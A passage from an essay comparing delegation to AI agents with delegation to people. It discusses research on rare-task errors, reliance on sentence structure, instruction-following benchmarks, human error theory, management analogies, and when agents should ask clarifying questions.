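Most of the gap between common and rare tasks disappeared with o1. On acronyms, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, where GPT-4 had scored 3%. But scores that close to perfect could hide a remaining weakness, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 again did better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. On ciphers, it did about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12 when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but worse with 12, the rarer shift, when the answer was improbable. It also generated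 far more working text for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, even where its accuracy was the same.

The probability of the answer still had a large effect. On the cipher task, accuracy rose from 47% on the least probable sentences to 92% on the most probable.

So the prediction held for a model trained to reason, but on the ordinary versions of these tasks a user would hardly notice the difference between common and rare cases. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid the problem by using components that involve no judgement of probability, such as a tool that runs Python code, which many agents now have. An agent that writes a short program to decode the message can shift by two as reliably as by three. But such a program can't work out what the manager meant by "old", so the remedy for ciphers doesn't obviously help with requests.

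The latest model in the 2024 tests was o1-preview, so they don't show whether the effect persists in 2026 models. The results for o1 suggest testing for it on tasks where a model's accuracy is still well below 100%, since easy puzzles probably wouldn't reveal it.

### When sentence structure outweighs meaning

If questions about geography nearly always have the same grammatical structure in the training text, a model might learn to rely too much on the structure and too little on the words. In an example from *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025), a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but no meaning.

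To test the idea under controlled conditions, the researchers further trained three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 artificial examples. Each type of fact had its own sentence structure. For instance, a sentence linking a place to its country might use the words "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The researchers kept the wording bland so that only the structure indicated the subject. They then asked the models for the same facts using sentence structures from a different subject.

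In the largest model, accuracy fell from 94% with the familiar structure to 40% with the borrowed one. When the researchers kept the familiar structure but replaced key words with their opposites, the model still completed the sentence with the original fact 93% of the time, even though the meaning had changed. Neither a larger model nor instruction training removed the effect. However, when random words filled the familiar structure, as in the question about Paris and clouds, the largest model gave the original answer only 13% of the time. The nonsense question is therefore an extreme case, and structure alone was seldom enough to produce the original answer in this experiment.

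The experiment shows that a model can learn this shortcut if its training data contain it. It doesn't show how often ordinary training data do, because the researchers built a perfect link between subject and structure into their examples. To investigate that, they tested existing models on tasks such as classifying short texts as positive, negative or neutral. They separated the instruction templates on which a model had answered correctly from those on which it had not, then replaced some of the words with synonyms. GPT-4o was then 69% accurate on the templates it had previously answered correctly and 36% accurate on the others. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored 85% and 48%.

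This way of dividing the templates produces part of the gap by itself, because a model that failed on one phrasing will probably fail again when one word is replaced with a synonym. The figures are good evidence that phrasing changed the answers, but weaker evidence that sentence structure was the reason. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick speculative because they could not confirm that those models had been trained on the relevant data. On one task, Llama-4-Maverick's results looked more like memorised answers than reliance on structure. The study included no reasoning models, so it doesn't show whether the effect persists in the agents people use in 2026.

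These errors come closer to misreading than the cipher errors do, because the model responds to something other than what the sentence means. In the accountancy office, an equivalent agent would archive the files when the manager writes "Clear out the old client files before Friday" and delete them when the manager writes "Before Friday, the old client files need clearing out". A human assistant would hardly notice the difference in wording. Background about Harlow would not explain the change, because the agent would have the same background both times.

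### Instructions that run against habit

Post-training also creates patterns, because the people who write example answers for models usually follow the same conventions, like stating correct facts, using tidy lists and adding explanatory comments to code. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English. Its eight types of question require something these conventions discourage, such as code with no comments, a set number of typing errors, or deliberately wrong answers to easy questions.

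An earlier version of the paper, *Inverse IFEval* (2025), gives an example of each type. In one, the model must give ten pieces of advice on building a good physique without using separate paragraphs, numbers or bullet points. On English questions of this type, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus scored 47 out of 100 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73. These instructions are clear, and a model that produces a bulleted list anyway has violated them.

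Some of the other questions are less convincing as tests of following instructions. In one, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model has to choose how many they assemble together in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. The ideal response points out the error, although the model isn't told to do that. A person sitting an exam might well pick 1,519, the closest option.

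Overall, the best English scores came from OpenAI's o3 (75.7), o3-mini (74.7) and GPT-5 (73.7). Models that reason before answering generally did better than those that don't, but the gain was uneven. These are the English scores for two versions of Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba:

| Type of question | Reasons before answering | Answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| All eight types | 54.2 | 40.3 |
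| Unusual formatting | 57.9 | 21.7 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 58.4 | 21.9 |
| Code without comments | 79.7 | 85.4 |
| Faulty questions | 5.9 | 34.8 |

Reasoning before answering seems to have helped this model break its formatting habits, but it made the model much less likely to object to a faulty question. An ordinary benchmark can miss the problem. The version that answers directly ranked fifth on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following, but fifteenth on this benchmark.

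Newer models have improved, but not by much. *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, gives five models scores between 70.2 and 80.6. In *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash scores 80.9 and GPT-5 mini 74.8. ByteDance also helped create the benchmark, and the model cards' tests may differ slightly from the original study's. Even so, habits still seem to have interfered with some models in use in 2026. The cards do not cover the strongest models available at the end of the year.

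Zhang and colleagues report no human results, so we can't tell from these scores whether people would do better. They do not claim that the instructions are useful in themselves, but compare them to IQ test items, which may measure something general even though nobody meets them in daily life.

Zhang and colleagues trace these habits to post-training, in which a developer chooses what to reward and what example answers should look like. If they are right, predicting internet text is only part of the cause, and a model's use of bullet points is more like a new employee's habit of writing in a previous employer's house style.

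### People match patterns too

The main reply to these arguments comes from James Reason's *Human Error* (1990), which sets out to identify mental processes that many types of error share. On Reason's account, memory usually supplies the next thought or action through two fast processes. Similarity matching finds stored patterns that resemble the current situation. If several fit, or there is too little to go on, frequency gambling selects the one the person has used most often. Conscious reasoning can overrule the result, but it is slow, takes effort and can handle only a little at a time. So when a situation is underspecified, people tend to do what they usually do in similar ones.

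Al Genubi (2022), in *Human error*, quotes a line from the book saying that people, given the choice, "would prefer to act as context-specific pattern recognizers" rather than calculate. An agent that only matches patterns is therefore doing something that people do for much of the day.

Reason's later chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* describes a trick that many children know. The questioner asks which tree acorns come from ("oak"), what noise a frog makes ("croak"), what a funny story is called ("joke"), what another name for a cape is ("cloak"), and what rises from a bonfire ("smoke"). When the questioner then asks what the white of an egg is called, most people say "yolk". Reason gives three causes: the earlier answers all rhyme with "yolk", the question unusually contains an answer ("the white"), and the other correct answer, "albumen", is a rarer word than "yolk", which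 is strongly tied to eggs.

The last cause closely resembles the effect of answer probability on GPT-4. The question has a definite answer, but it is an unusual word, and a common word that nearly fits takes its place. The same chapter describes train drivers who see a red signal as green because it has always been green at that point on the line, an error it links to the Harrow rail disaster of 1952. Reason writes that in familiar tasks people sometimes accept "a crude match to what is expected".

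His account covers errors of habit at least as well. One of his categories is the misapplied good rule, in which someone treats a new problem as one they have been trained for. An assistant would make this mistake by deleting Harlow's folder because a previous employer closed accounts after two years of silence. A model that adds comments to code after the user has asked for none may be making the same mistake. In both cases, practice has made one response so strong that the instruction fails to displace it.

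People also tend towards the usual response, as Reason describes, so the same tendency in models is not an argument for a difference in kind. The similarity does not show that people and models share a mechanism, though, because Bayes' rule would lead any system that learns from experience, even a spam filter, to favour what has been common before when it is unsure of the answer.

### Where the likeness runs out

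The effect of rare tasks is only partly like a human error. McCoy and colleagues observe that we would expect a person who can decode a message with a shift of 13 to manage any other shift, because the method is the same. The slow conscious process that Reason describes explains why. A person who has never met a shift of two can count letters on their fingers, though they will probably take longer and make occasional mistakes. GPT-4, without step-by-step working, had no comparable process. Newer models have become more like people in this respect. The working text that o1 produces looks like a partial substitute for the conscious process, since o1 wrote more of it for some rare tasks and did much better on them.

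The kinds of errors may still differ. A person who loses track while decoding a cipher would normally get some letters wrong or give up, and would be unlikely to produce a complete sentence about the apocalypse. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* makes a rare direct comparison between people and models, using the Wason selection task. In a typical version, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with a vowel must have an even number on its back. The solver has to choose which two cards to turn over to check the rule. The correct cards are the vowel and the odd number, but people more often choose the vowel and the even number because the rule mentions both. This error is called matching bias.

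The language models in the study chose correctly more often than the people did. When the models were wrong, they were more likely than people to pick a number card along with a card the rule doesn't apply to, such as a consonant. Neither group chose at random. A manager who knew only that the models scored higher might reasonably expect fewer familiar mistakes, and would not look for unfamiliar ones.

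Sensitivity to the form of a request is the best candidate for a real difference, though people show it too. Rhymes that have nothing to do with eggs lead people to answer "yolk", and Schneier and Sanders point out that the wording of a poll changes people's answers. But the yolk trick depends on a run of rhyming questions and a quick reply, and rewording a poll question often changes its emphasis. Reason's account gives no obvious grounds for expecting a person who knows where Paris is to forget it when a sentence is structured like one about musical genres, which is roughly what happened to OLMo-2.

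Formatting would make an even better test, because it can change while every word stays the same. Language models learn to predict line breaks and bullet points along with words, and these carry information about the kind of document they appear in. People use layout too, and a badly laid-out page can make them miss a line. But it would be surprising if a human assistant archived the client files when the request came as a sentence and deleted them when it came as the only bullet point in a list.

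Shaib and colleagues had no human comparison group, so the difference is still a conjecture about people as well as about current agents. A fairly small experiment could test it. Researchers could send the same request as a plain sentence, a bullet point and a form entry to a group of office workers and to several current agents, then count how often each acted differently across the three formats. They would also need to send each version more than once, because an agent may act differently on two runs of the same text, and they could mistake that variation for an effect of the format.

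## The case for a mixed answer: the same problem, a different kind of worker

On the mixed view, delegating to an AI agent poses the same problem as delegating to a person, but the agent may differ from a person in what it remembers, when it asks questions and what it assumes. Each of these needs to be checked separately, because an agent might make much the same assumptions as a person and still forget things that no person would.

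Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, argued in *Management as AI superpower* (January 2026) that delegating to AI agents and delegating to people pose the same problem. Software developers write requirements documents, film directors hand out shot lists, and the Marines use a five-paragraph order covering situation, mission, execution, administration and command. Mollick reports that such documents work remarkably well as prompts for AI agents. He thinks this is because they answer the same questions, such as what the work is for, where the worker's authority ends, what counts as finished, and what to check before reporting back. His evidence is a four-day class whose students, mostly executive MBAs, built working prototypes of start-ups, though few had ever coded. He credits their experience of defining work in their own fields, but he had no comparison class without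 that experience.

Mollick's rule for deciding when to delegate to an AI would work for any worker. Suppose a task would take the delegator H hours, briefing the worker and checking the result takes C hours, and the worker succeeds with probability p. If the delegator redoes the task after every failure, delegating saves on average

pH − C

hours. In Mollick's example, H is seven hours, p is 72% and checking takes one hour. He puts the saving at three hours, which leaves about an hour for writing the prompt and waiting. The 72% is how often expert judges rated work by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as equal to or better than a human expert's, so p might be lower for a request as loose as "Clear out the old client files". The formula also treats a failure as lost time and nothing worse, which would not be true of losing Harlow's folder.

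The same formula applies to a contractor and an agent, but with different numbers. For Mollick, the main difference is that AI labour is abundant and cheap, so knowing what to ask for becomes the scarce skill. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, also expect management lessons to carry over. They note that an organisation can add as many agents as it needs and set them to work at once, but is left with the hard job of dividing up the work.

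### From intern to wizard

Mollick has changed his analogy several times. In an interview for Microsoft's WorkLab, he recommended treating AI like an intern, by giving it context and constraints and pointing out its errors so that it can improve. In *On the necessity of a sin* (spring 2024), he suggested thinking of it as an "alien person". He argued that its invented facts, false confidence and occasional laziness looked more like human errors than machine errors. He also argued that managers and teachers were often its best users because they were practised at seeing another point of view. He said he was speaking metaphorically and accepted that the comparison had risks, such as users confiding in what feels like a person and forgetting that a company receives the information.

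By November 2024, in *Getting started with AI*, he had decided that the intern analogy made people use AI in very constrained ways. He wrote that the leading models were probably better than any intern his readers would hire, "but also weirder". He proposed an infinitely patient new coworker who forgets everything between conversations. This analogy keeps the human idea of a new coworker but adds an alien patience and forgetfulness.

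Each part leads to different advice. The coworker is new, so the user should spell out what a report is for and who will read it. It forgets, so the user should supply the background again each time. It never gets annoyed, so the user can ask for thirty ideas, where a person might reasonably refuse after five. The accountancy manager can use this mixed view to decide which habits to keep and which to change.

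Forgetting is probably the most outdated part of the analogy. How much an agent forgets depends on the product as well as the model, and Mollick had already mentioned chatbots with longer memories across conversations. An agent that keeps notes or can search the manager's email forgets less than the analogy implies.

In September 2025, in *On Working with Wizards*, Mollick raised a different problem with comparing agents to coworkers. A user can watch a coworker and correct the work along the way, but the newer agents took a vague request and returned a finished product. He gave Claude Opus 4.1 a teaching spreadsheet about a desk manufacturer and asked for one about a cheese shop. The agent twice fixed errors without being asked, and Mollick found no substantive mistakes, though he would have assumed fewer business days in the year. He noticed that default because he knew the file well.

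By June 2026, AIs were settling more details by default. Carrigan (2026), in *The declining potential for agency with LLMs*, quotes Mollick on a map for which an AI had made hundreds of small judgement calls without giving him a chance to weigh in. A human contractor also settles many details without the client seeing, so the difference may be one of degree. In *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence* (2026), Mollick still compares AIs with people, writing that they are not people but often act enough like them for this to be a good mental model.

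### Two objections to human analogies

Graham Lee, a software developer, argues in *Management is the wrong analogy for LLM augmentation* that the comparison between managing people and using a language model fails in both directions. A good manager helps people learn and advance, but a language model has no career and does not learn from working with its user. A manager who kept rewording a request until an employee gave the desired answer, or who wrote rules in capitals with more and more exclamation marks, would soon be in trouble with HR. Lee would treat an agent as a tool, like a text editor with a chat window. If a human comparison is necessary, he prefers an outsourcing agency in another country, where the client cannot rely on shared norms and has to write everything down. He thinks even this is a poor match, because an agency learns over time and takes the initiative when it meets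 a problem nobody mentioned.

Lee and Mollick disagree less than their titles suggest. Lee mostly discusses looking after staff, while Mollick discusses writing briefs, which Lee's outsourcing client also has to do. Lee's claim that these tools cannot show initiative looks too strong, given the repairs to Mollick's spreadsheet. Lee's point about rewording is better. A delegator can try six versions of a sentence on an agent with little effort and without offending anyone, but may never do so if they think of the agent as a colleague.

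Researchers may have a similar blind spot. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, examine five human-like assumptions that they believe narrow the field. Three of them affect how models deal with instructions:

- Developers often train models by giving them instructions as if speaking to a person. Ibrahim and Cheng cite work from 2024 in which training without such instructions did as well on various tasks.
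- Researchers measure models with tests designed for people, which can miss failures that people don't have. Their example is the effect of rare tasks and improbable answers that McCoy and colleagues found.
- Users talk to models as they would to people, relying on shared context and tone, although structured and sometimes unintuitive prompts often work better. Ibrahim and Cheng suggest interfaces with guided steps and suggested inputs.

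A guided form might prompt the accountancy manager to state which files to work on, what to do with them, and why the deadline is Friday. But such a form would also help the human assistant, and the Marines' five-paragraph order is already close to one. So a remedy found by setting the human analogy aside may still suit human workers.

Ibrahim and Cheng show that human-like language has become more common in research abstracts, and they list promising alternatives that have had less attention. This doesn't establish that the language caused the neglect. They credit human-like thinking with real advances, including instruction training, and argue for using it alongside the alternatives.

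### When the delegator has not decided

Mollick's advice assumes that the manager knows what the sentence about old files means. In *Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue that people often turn to AI before they have worked out what they want. The name comes from the 1940 film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water, falls asleep and wakes to a flood. In a "Fantasia interaction", the system acts on a half-formed request as if it were finished. For instance, an applicant might ask for a draft of a personal statement before deciding what story to tell.

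They find causes in both the users and the systems. People prefer quick results, misjudge what the system can do, and cannot easily put some of their wishes into words. Post-training teaches models to produce a good answer in one go, and a single text box encourages one-shot requests. The result may be work the user has to undo, or an answer that satisfies at first but causes trouble later. The user may also become anchored to the first draft, so that later versions are only variations on it.

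This kind of failure is neither a misreading nor an instruction violation, the two categories distinguished earlier. If the manager had not yet decided whether a silent client counts as old, there was no intention for the agent to misread when it deleted Harlow's folder. Missing context doesn't explain the failure well either, since the manager had no further fact to send.

Clarifying questions may not be enough. Jo and colleagues point out that methods for training models to ask such questions generally assume that the user already has an answer. If the agent asks how old a folder must be to count as old, the manager might invent a number. It might work better to show the manager a dozen folders of different ages and ask which ones it would be a mistake to lose. That would waste the time of a manager who already knew the cutoff, so Jo and colleagues want systems to choose between helping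 people to think, asking for information and doing the work.

Their paper is mainly an argument built on other people's research. In their own test, they looked qualitatively at two existing training methods in realistic scenarios, with no human assistants for comparison. Unsettled wishes are also an old problem, one the software firms described when they complained of moving targets. The speed may be new, because an agent may finish in minutes, whereas a manager whose contractor cannot start until next week has time to reconsider.

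### A fair comparison

Checking the differences one at a time requires tests that don't favour either kind of worker. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows psychology's distinction between competence (what a creature knows or can do) and performance (what it does on a given occasion). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so their clumsiness had hidden what they knew. Chimpanzees cannot speak English, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried teaching one sign language. It learned some words but not the grammar. The fairer tests removed an apparent difference between babies and adults but confirmed one between chimpanzees and humans.

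Firestone found both outcomes in research on image recognition. Some programs that had to choose from a fixed list of labels confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These mistakes seem bizarre, but people who also had to choose from such labels agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict. But nine programs that learned several other visual relations could barely tell whether two shapes were the same, which people do easily. Firestone considers that difference deep. The programs are old, but the reasoning applies to agents, and it suggests four rules for comparing them with people.

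Both workers need the same information. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) describes a study in which people beat language models at handling nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Similarly, if the assistant in the accountancy office spent a week meeting the clients and the agent got one sentence, a test comparing them would mostly measure how much the week helped.

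A fair comparison also needs to give people and agents the same chance to ask. *GAIN* (2026) comes close, with 1,200 scenarios in which models and people with work experience choose to comply with a norm, deviate from it or escalate the decision. Seven people judged each scenario, using the same instructions as the models. But picking "escalate" from three options is easier than realising, unprompted, that you should interrupt the manager.

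Equal stakes are harder to arrange. Firestone notes that psychologists reward rats with water, children with stickers and adults with money, because the same reward would not motivate them all. But researchers can make the files equally realistic for both workers and describe the consequences of a wrong deletion in the same words. They can also follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, under which developers should report how much time human participants had and how the testers motivated them.

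Finally, agents and people have to be scored the same way, with actual human performance as the standard. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", or judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Shattuck's company commanders would have fallen well short of a standard that assumed officers reliably carry out their commander's intent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI to a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, but office assistants would be a more useful comparison for the client files.

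A judge should not mark an agent down merely because it reached the right result by an unfamiliar method. Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake "mechanistic chauvinism". They argue that a model can add if it uses a general method, even an unusual one, but not if it looks up memorised sums.

A manager can't necessarily decide whom to trust with the files from a fair test of competence. If the agent would have kept Harlow's folder had the request been laid out differently, it was capable of the task, but the folder is still gone. The manager also needs to know how each worker performs under ordinary office conditions.

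### Four disputes

The mixed view can be too comfortable, because its defenders could explain any result by calling it a similarity or a difference after the fact. To be testable, it has to say beforehand where agents and people will differ. The three views make different predictions about four disputed points:

| Dispute | Same kind | Different in kind | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the worker notice what is missing, and ask? | With equal information and an equal chance to ask, people and agents miss similar gaps. | Agents go ahead despite gaps that people notice, even when asking is easy. | Both often fail to ask, but for different reasons, so different changes help. |
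| What does the worker assume when it does not ask? | Both choose the usual reading, and the same facts correct both. | Agents' assumptions follow the training text and shift with wording, even when the facts are in front of them. | Both use defaults, but from different experience. Local facts close much of the gap. |
| What happens to clear instructions once work is under way? | Both lose track in long or busy tasks, and reminders help both. | Agents break clear rules in situations where people would keep them. | Both slip, but at different points, such as when an instruction drops out of an agent's context window. |
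| Does "it only matches patterns" lead people to the right fix? | No. It distracts them from writing a better brief. | Yes. It points them to checks and limits designed for machines. | Only for some failures. For others they need ordinary management. |

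## First dispute: does the worker notice what is missing, and ask?

To say whether people or AI agents ask too little, we need a rule for how much they should ask. Answering a question about every folder would take the accountancy manager at least as long as sorting the files alone, but a worker who never asked would sooner or later delete something important.

### When a question is worth its cost

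The simplest rule weighs a wrong guess against an interruption. If a worker who guesses has a probability q of being wrong, a wrong guess costs the manager L minutes, and a question costs the manager c minutes, the worker should ask when

qL > c

Suppose it would take ten hours to rebuild the folder of a client who turned out to be active, and three minutes to answer a question about it. Then L is 600 minutes and c is 3 minutes, so the worker should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 200.

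The worker can also leave the folder alone. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes how a program can choose between doing nothing, asking and going ahead. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had opened, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and could fill in a calendar entry. Horvitz weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Acting is better than not acting only when the probability that the user wants the action is above p*, the point at which the two have equal expected value.

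The same method works for one of the manager's folders. These costs are invented, in minutes of the manager's time:

| What the worker does | The manager wants the folder gone | The manager wants to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes it | 0 | 600 |
| Leaves it alone | 20 | 0 |
| Asks | 3 | 3 |

If p is the probability that the manager wants the folder gone, deleting it wastes 600(1 − p) minutes on average and leaving it wastes 20p. These are equal when p is about 97%, so a worker who cannot ask should delete the folder only when p is higher than that. A worker who can ask should leave the folder alone when p is below 15%, delete it when p is above 99.5%, and ask in between. If the worker archives the folder instead of deleting it, and restoring it takes ten minutes, the upper limit for asking drops from 99.5% to 70%. A worker who archives can therefore ask much less often than one who deletes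 and still serve the manager well.

The calculation assumes that the manager answers promptly and correctly. If the manager is away until Monday, waiting for an answer means missing the deadline. But the worker can save time by asking about forty doubtful folders in a single list. Horvitz also recommends doing less, but doing it correctly, when the user's goal is uncertain. When LookOut could not determine the time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user do the rest. A worker could move the doubtful folders to one place for the manager to check.

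So a silent worker may be doing the right thing. A worker who should have asked may have missed the gap and so underestimated q, or may not know how much Harlow matters and so underestimated L. A human worker may also weigh the embarrassment of asking, which the manager does not feel. A low rate of questions does not show which of these happened, or whether anything went wrong.

### How often people and models ask

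Shaikh and colleagues counted questions in three sets of conversations. Two sets, WildChat and Bing Chat, are people's conversations with OpenAI models. In the third, MultiWOZ, a person played the assistant. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label the purpose of each turn, such as clarifying, correcting a misunderstanding or asking for more.

They report that language models were three times less likely than humans to clarify. That figure compares the models, which clarified in 2% of their turns, with their users, who clarified in 6%. But users and assistants have different jobs, and the users' 6% can include turns in which they clarified their own meaning. For delegation, it is better to compare models with people in the assistant's role. The people playing the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in 2% of their turns.

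The gap was wider for follow-up questions, which build on what someone has said to ask for something further. Users asked 15.6 times as many as the models did, whereas in MultiWOZ the human users asked 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. Part of the difference between these ratios could come from users asking chatbots for more than they would ask a person.

Models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Shaikh and colleagues classify this as a way of dealing with uncertainty, since a long answer can cover several possible meanings. This may work for a reader, who can skip what is irrelevant. It is less useful when the work consists of actions, because an agent cannot both delete Harlow's folder and keep it.

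The models' users corrected misunderstandings in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% for users who had a human assistant. This suggests that the models needed to clarify more than the human assistants did, even though both clarified equally often. But the people in MultiWOZ may have had easier tasks. The datasets are also hard to compare directly, and MultiWOZ supplied only 980 messages. If half of those came from assistants, 2% is about ten messages. Clarifications were also hard to distinguish from follow-ups, which caused much of the early disagreement when three of the researchers labelled a sample by hand.

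Another drawback of counting every turn is that most turns may need no question. The researchers therefore built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. They trained a model to predict from the request alone whether the user would later have to correct, clarify or extend it. The hard cases include a block of code with no instructions. Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly asked no question on 96% of the requests that needed none. On the other requests, they took suitable initiative about 2% of the time.

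No people answered the RIFTS requests, so there is no human figure to compare with the 2%. The models could ask when prompted to, however. When the researchers added an instruction to ask wherever their predictor flagged likely trouble, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly between asking and answering 54% of the time, while the unaided models averaged 23%. All of these models are now old, and the score counts questions but doesn't measure whether they led to better work.

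### What people ask about

In the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, two people build a structure out of coloured blocks. The architect can see the target structure but cannot touch the blocks, so the builder has to work from the architect's typed instructions. This is a small case of delegation in which the worker can ask questions at any time.

In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 of these dialogues in which experts had marked both the questions and the phrases that could refer to more than one thing. The dialogues contained 182 clarifying questions and 218 requests for confirmation, but people hardly ever asked about the ambiguous phrases. The study found only one case in which a later clarifying question was close to being about such a phrase.

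Many of the ambiguities did no harm. If the architect says "that's perfect", the builder can carry on without knowing exactly which blocks "that" covers. People mostly asked about properties the instruction had left out, such as colour or direction. They also tried to guess the plan, with questions such as "Are we repeating the structure?" Often they placed the blocks first and then asked "like that?"

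The researchers then gave several language models the same conversations up to the points where a question might help. The models asked sensible questions about colour and position, and sometimes about an ambiguous phrase that the human builder had not asked about. In one dialogue, the architect referred to "the previous one". The human builder guessed, placed the block wrongly, corrected it and asked "like that?" A model given the same dialogue asked which of two positions the architect meant. At 16 places where a phrase could refer to more than one object, the human builders asked no relevant questions and Llama 3.3 70B asked five. None of the models asked for confirmation as the builder did with "like that?"

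This is one of the few studies in which people and models faced the same gaps, and it offers little evidence that people notice gaps that models overlook. But the comparison favoured the models, because their prompt required them to include a question if an instruction might be unclear. The counts are also tiny, and one person judged which questions were relevant.

Madge and colleagues also suggest that reasoning helps models ask questions. An older model, Llama 2 13B, asked 276 questions with the ordinary prompt, 303 when told to think step by step, and 327 when it also saw a worked example. The example showed a builder noticing an ambiguity and asking about it, so some of the last increase may have come from copying it.

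The human builders' habit makes sense under the asking rule. A misplaced block takes seconds to move and the architect is watching, so placing it and asking "like that?" is quicker than settling every phrase beforehand. The same habit would be disastrous with the client files if the worker deleted them, because the manager would see the result only after the files were gone. It would work well if the worker archived a handful of folders and showed them to the manager before doing the rest.

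### Recognising ambiguity and acting on it

A worker who says nothing about an ambiguous request may not have noticed the ambiguity, or may have noticed it and gone ahead anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to tell these cases apart by giving ten models the same 575 ambiguous questions and 425 clear ones in two ways. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because film versions from 1982, 1999 and 2014 starred different actresses. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, and most dated from 2023 to 2025.

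When Su and Cardie asked models whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they asked the models to answer the questions instead, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. Even the models that asked for clarification most often, from Anthropic's Claude family, did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

The gap is large, but "knowing" may be too strong a word for what the first test measured. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 100% on the ambiguous questions without distinguishing them from clear ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, correctly classifying about 90% of the clear questions but no more than 27% of the ambiguous ones.

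The second test may also have discouraged questions, because the researchers had asked the models for an answer. The stakes were low too. Someone who wanted the 1982 Annie and gets the 1999 one can say so in a few words, so under the asking rule a guess is often reasonable. Still, the results show that a model's failure to ask is only weak evidence that it cannot detect a gap.

Extra material made most models even less likely to ask. When Su and Cardie supplied Wikipedia passages relevant to each question, the models gave better answers but got no better at recognising ambiguous questions, and most became more inclined to call a question clear. An agent with access to the manager's shared drive could make the same mistake. It would find plenty of documents about old files but no explanation of what this manager means by "old", and might conclude that it has enough information to begin.

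Models and people also gave different reasons for calling a question ambiguous. People often pointed to missing scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. Models cited scope much less often, and more often cited a name shared by several people or things. If that carries over to office work, an agent may be quicker to ask which of two clients called Harlow the manager means than to ask how far back "old" goes.

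### Agents that can stop work

Unlike a chatbot answering a trivia question, an agent in the middle of a task can stop and wait. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The software company Cosmic puts the clarification rate on the most complex tasks at 16.4% of turns and the interruption rate at 7.1%.

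That is well above the 2% in the chatbot logs, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a turn in Claude Code can include many minutes of work, while a chatbot's turn is one reply. The increase with complexity doesn't prove good judgement. A longer task has more points at which something could be unclear, so Claude would stop more often per turn even if it were no more likely to ask at each one.

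Anthropic also used Claude to sort the reasons for stopping:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the 13% are clearly questions about what the user meant, though a choice between approaches can also reveal an unstated preference. When users interrupted Claude, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In at least some of those cases, Claude had presumably gone ahead without information it needed.

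Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the figures. The data also cover only one company's agent, doing mostly software work. Still, they show that an agent in everyday use can routinely ask questions, though older chatbot studies might suggest otherwise.

Agents that write research reports asked much less. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first examined two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent. In 176 of 203 cases, the researcher's final question contained information missing from the first version. The missing information was most often a limit on scope, such as a period or a population (45%), followed by a technical term (37%) and a preference about the answer (33%). Wen and colleagues then removed the same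 kinds of information from questions in three benchmarks and gave three agents both the original and altered questions.

They sorted the agents' responses to the vaguer questions into three groups. An agent could ask the user, state an assumption and carry on, or show no sign of noticing that anything was missing, which they called "unaware". These are the ranges across the three benchmarks for the vaguest versions:

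| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

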